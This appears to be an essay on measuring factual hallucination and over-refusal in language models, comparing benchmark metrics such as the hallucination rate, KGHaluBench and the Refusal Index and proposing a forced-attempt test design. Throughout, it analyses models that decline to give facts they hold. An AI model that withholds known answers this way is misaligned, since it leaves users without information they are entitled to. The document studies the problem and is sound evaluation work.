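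Another flaw in the hallucination rate is that it can rise when a model stops over-refusing. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered an extra 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines. It would still get 12% of the questions wrong, but the share it didn't answer correctly would fall from 21% to 20%, so its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%. The company's overall Intelligence Index weights accuracy at 10% and the hallucination rate at 5%, so the model would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination. The net loss is tiny, but a model that gives more right answers and no more wrong ones shouldn't lose points at all.

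### Two models with the same net score

Suppose a tester asks two models, X and Y, 200 questions about entities that both recognize. The tester knows that both models hold the answers to the same 100 questions and lack the answers to the other 100.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Held facts: answered correctly | 95 | 55 |
| Held facts: declined | 5 | 45 |
| Missing facts: answered wrongly | 40 | 0 |
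| Missing facts: declined | 60 | 100 |
| Net score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Hallucination rate | 38% | 0% |
| F-score | 57% | 43% |
| Over-refusal on held facts | 5% | 45% |

The net scores are equal because X's 40 extra right answers cancel out its 40 wrong ones. The hallucination rate makes Y look perfect, although Y withholds nearly half of what it knows. The F-score favors X but doesn't show that X guesses on 40% of the facts it lacks. Under the Intelligence Index's formula, which combines accuracy and the hallucination rate, each model gets about 7.8 of the 15 available points.

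A hospital might reasonably prefer Y, and a quiz app might prefer X. To choose, a buyer needs to know how often each model declines to answer when it has the fact and how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't. None of these scores provides either number.

The ranking also depends on the mix of questions. If each model held 150 of the 200 facts and behaved as before, X would have a net score of 61 and Y 41. If each held only 50, X would score −6 and Y 14. Removing easy questions shifts the mix toward missing facts. Haas and colleagues dropped questions that all the leading models they checked had answered correctly, and Artificial Analysis did much the same for version 1.1. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts with facts that many users want to know, but it also keeps only those that are difficult for models.

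This is sensible for a test that compares models' factual knowledge. But it would probably remove N's nationality and keep N's birth year, leaving few questions that could reveal over-refusal. Haas and colleagues also made sure that no two questions shared a source page. This prevents one page from counting many times, but it leaves few entities with two questions. The test can therefore hardly show whether a model responds differently to questions about the same person depending on whether it has the fact or lacks it.

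### Checking recognition before details

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring partial knowledge because it checks recognition and detail separately. For each entity picked at random from Wikidata, a model must write a 200-word overview that includes three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these were occupation, place of birth and children.

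A small language model first identifies the replies that decline to answer. A program then compares each remaining reply with the entity's Wikipedia description. If they differ too much, the reply counts as a hallucination about the entity itself. Otherwise it counts as aligned, and other models check the three details.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave aligned replies for 38.8% of the entities. Llama declined for 31.2% and hallucinated for 30.0%, while Gemma declined for 2.5% and hallucinated for 58.7%. Two models can therefore have the same rate of aligned replies even though one hallucinates about twice as often.

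Robertson and colleagues conclude that the two models have equally broad knowledge, but Llama may know more. When the models didn't decline, 56% of Llama's replies were aligned, compared with 40% of Gemma's. Some of Llama's refusals could therefore have been about entities it was able to describe, but only forcing it to attempt those answers would show how many.

These hallucinations were also failures to identify the entity, which isn't the mistake a model makes about N. In replies that passed the first check, Llama got 52.5% of the details wrong and Gemma 51.7%, so Llama's greater readiness to decline gave it no advantage once it had recognized the entity.

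The test discourages models from expressing justified doubt. Its instructions require a model to cover every requested detail if it recognizes the entity, and the judge counts a missing detail as wrong. A model that described a person well but admitted that it didn't know the birth year would certainly lose the point for that detail, even though a model with partial knowledge ought to reply that way. If it wrote "1963" instead, it would have a 30% chance of keeping the point.

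Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, about 55% of the replies that didn't decline were hallucinations about the entity, compared with 12% among larger commercial models. Errors on details fell much less, from about 52% to 27%. About 40% of replies from the more capable models had exactly one detail wrong or missing. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But as models improve, a growing share of their errors will probably be the kind that matters for N, where the model identifies the right person but gets a detail wrong.

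### Why invented names can't reveal the problem

Some researchers ask models about people, places or works that don't exist, because "I don't know" is then always an acceptable answer, so the tester doesn't have to find out what the model knows. These questions reveal the crudest failure, which is making up a biography for a name that nobody has.

Tests that use only invented names can't catch a model that guesses facts about real people it recognizes. Suppose a model declines only when it doesn't recognize a name. If asked for the birth years of 500 invented novelists, it declines every time and gets a perfect score. But if the novelists are real and it knows little more than their names, it guesses all 500 birth years and gets about 350 wrong. The results of Cheng and colleagues and of Fan and colleagues fit this pattern, since their models declined more reliably when a subject was invented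 than when it was real.

Invented names can't reveal over-refusal, because there are no facts about them to know. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on them. A good test could include some invented names as a check, but it should report those results separately. If it averaged them with the results for real names, a model could raise its score by noticing strange names.

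### A test that would tell them apart

A sound test would first establish what the model knows and then observe what it says when it is free to decline. It could work in five steps:

1. The tester chooses several hundred real entities, spread evenly over popularity bands, and several facts about each. As in a good training set, the same type of fact should be held for some entities and missing for others.
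2. The tester runs forced attempts, asking each question 20 times in separate conversations. A fact counts as held if at least 18 answers are right.
3. The tester asks the same questions again in an ordinary way and lets the model reply as it likes.
4. A judge labels each reply as a plain answer, a hedged answer, a partial answer, a refusal for lack of knowledge, or a refusal on privacy or safety grounds. It also marks every answer, including the hedged and partial ones, as right or wrong.
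5. The tester reports how often each label occurs for held facts and for missing facts, in each popularity band.

The same label then means different things depending on whether the model holds the fact.

| Reply | If the fact is held (N's nationality) | If the fact is missing (N's birth year) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | What the user needs | A guess presented as fact |
| Hedged answer | Needless doubt | Justified doubt |
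| Partial answer | Needlessly vague | Useful if the decade is right |
| "I don't know" | Over-refusal | Justified, though it leaves out the decade |
| Privacy refusal | Counted separately | Counted separately |

Twenty attempts separate facts the model has from facts it lacks fairly well. N's nationality, which the model gets right 97% of the time, would pass about 98% of the time, and the birth year would almost never pass. The decade of birth, which the model gets right 80% of the time, would pass about 21% of the time, compared with 38% if the tester ran ten attempts and required nine right answers. The tester should also record the share of right answers, because for facts like the decade, whether declining is justified depends on the confidence threshold.

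The closest published method is the Refusal Index, introduced in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers run a test once with refusals allowed, then make the model answer the questions it declined. They use the two runs to estimate the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. A model scores 1 if it is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

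Unlike the other scores, the index uses forced attempts, but it doesn't measure over-refusal. In the example, X would score about 0.84. Y would score almost exactly 1, even though it declines to give 45% of the facts it holds, because it never answers a question it would get wrong. The index measures how well a model ranks questions by difficulty, whereas over-refusal depends on how difficult a question must be before the model declines, so a tester needs to measure both. Because the second run is a single attempt, a lucky guess also counts as knowledge, and N's birth year would appear to be known 30% of the time.

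### Comparing facts about the same name

A model that decides whether to answer from the name alone can still score well when held and missing facts have separate rates. Suppose a third model, Z, is asked ten questions about each of 20 novelists. It holds nine of the ten facts about each of the ten most famous novelists, and one of the ten facts about each of the others. Z answers every question about the famous ten and declines the rest.

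Z scores well even though it can't tell a held fact from a missing one about any person. It gets 90 questions right and ten wrong and declines 100, for a net score of 40, which is higher than X's or Y's. It over-refuses on 10% of held facts and guesses on 10% of missing ones. Its hallucination rate is 9%, and its Refusal Index would be about 0.95.

To expose this, the tester should take each entity that has both held and missing facts and calculate

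share of missing facts declined − share of held facts declined.

Z would score zero for every novelist, because it either answers every question about a given novelist or declines them all. A model that gave N's nationality but declined to give N's birth year would score 100 percentage points on those two facts. Averaging the scores over all the names would show whether the model's decision to answer depends on the question or only on the name.

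The difference shouldn't replace the two rates. If each model's rates were the same for every name, X and Y would both score 55 points, even though X declines 60% of missing facts and 5% of held ones, while Y declines 100% and 45%. The popularity bands matter too, because a model may separate held from missing facts well for famous people and treat everyone else as Z does.

### How the wording of the prompt changes refusals

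How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on its instructions. AA-Omniscience tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. It also asks for only the answer, which discourages hedging. People who ask a chatbot about a novelist don't usually give either instruction, so AA-Omniscience's refusal rates may not match what users see.

Pan, Xu and colleagues compared system prompts that made five models more or less willing to answer SimpleQA questions. All five models had a lower F-score under the most cautious prompt. The Refusal Index rose for some models and fell for others, so its average change looks close to zero. Regardless of direction, its relative change was about a third as large as the F-score's. The Refusal Index is more stable than the F-score, but a tester still shouldn't rely on a single prompt.

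Wording seems to matter much less for what models can recall. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the source text with more natural versions of the same questions, and found no significant effect on performance in 104 comparisons. A tester can therefore use a few phrasings for the forced attempts and spend more effort varying the instructions in the second run. One condition should have no instructions about declining, since most people use chatbots without them.

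### Mistakes by the judge

Judges are least reliable on the replies that are most important to tell apart in this test. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's original judge grade each reply ten times, with a lot of randomness, and examined those with the most inconsistent grades. Two of the four recurring patterns were claims that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find, and soft refusals or hedges. In one case, the question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in a department. The model replied that the series doesn't give an exact number, but he had been there a very long time. The reference answer was seven years.

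Partial answers cause similar trouble. In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues give "25" as an example of a partial answer when the reference is 24.8. But their instructions to the judge count "1.5" as incorrect when the reference is version 1.5.0, because the answer is incomplete. The judge described in *Cortex* (2026) must mark incomplete answers as incorrect and vague ones as not attempted. If a question asks for a year, "in the 1960s" could get either label. If each wrong answer loses a point, the label determines whether giving the decade gets no penalty or the same penalty as giving a wrong year, such as 1936.

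High overall agreement between judges doesn't show that they classify refusals and partial answers reliably. Calderon and colleagues found that judges based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of replies, but most of their disagreements involved partial or unattempted answers. Such answers made up under 5% of replies, and leaving them out made almost no difference to a study of recall, but they would be a large part of the data in a study of refusals and partial answers. In *KGHaluBench*, automated checks agreed with people 79% of the time on whether a reply described the right entity and 88% of the time on details.

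The best remedy is to have people label several hundred replies and report the judge's accuracy for each label. This would catch mistakes such as the judge marking refusals as correct, which happened with Gemma's replies in Brzezinka's larger study. People should also check the reference answers. If the reference for N's nationality is wrong, the forced attempts will make the fact look missing, and the model's correct answer will count as a hallucination.

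### Facts that appear only after reasoning

Calderon and colleagues found that leading models needed reasoning to recall 10–20% of the facts in their test. If a tester allowed reasoning in the forced attempts but not in the second run, a model that declined to give those facts would seem to over-refuse, even though it couldn't have recalled them without reasoning.

The two runs should therefore use the same settings, and a developer who offers modes with and without reasoning should test both. Comparing the modes would also show which facts a model declines to give without reasoning but can recall with it. For those facts, the best response is probably to think longer, which a label of "held" or "missing" wouldn't show.

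### Refusals on privacy grounds

A model may be able to give a person's birth date but withhold it because the person is alive. Jackson and colleagues use one label for all refusals, so their scores don't distinguish this case from one where the model lacks the fact. The effect on scores could be large for questions about people. In Brzezinka's larger study, Gemma 4 declined these far more often than questions about cities.

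A judge can sort refusals by the reason the model gives, but a model might answer "I don't have that information" when it is following a privacy rule. A tester could check this by including writers who died long ago. If a model has learned the birth years of living and dead novelists equally well but declines to give them far more often for the living ones, a privacy rule is the most likely explanation. Refusals caused by that rule shouldn't count as over-refusal, whether or not the rule is a good one.

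### Size and cost

A tester needs about 1,050 held facts for each model to have an 80% chance of telling an over-refusal rate of 5% from one of 8%. To report results by popularity band, the tester needs that many in each band. Several facts about one person provide less independent evidence than the same number of facts about different people, so the tester should add names before adding facts per name.

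The test should be affordable for any developer that trains its own models, even with several sets of instructions in the second run. Calderon and colleagues spent about $500 to test a leading model on 2,150 facts, with ten tasks per fact and eight replies per task. That is 172,000 replies, or twice as many with the reasoning runs. Asking 2,000 questions 20 times with forced attempts and five times in the ordinary way would take 50,000 replies.

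Keeping the questions private would matter more, because a developer could train a model on a published set and make it appear to know facts it would otherwise lack. Artificial Analysis publishes only a sample of its questions. When it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991. A small public sample can therefore let outsiders check a test without revealing most of it.
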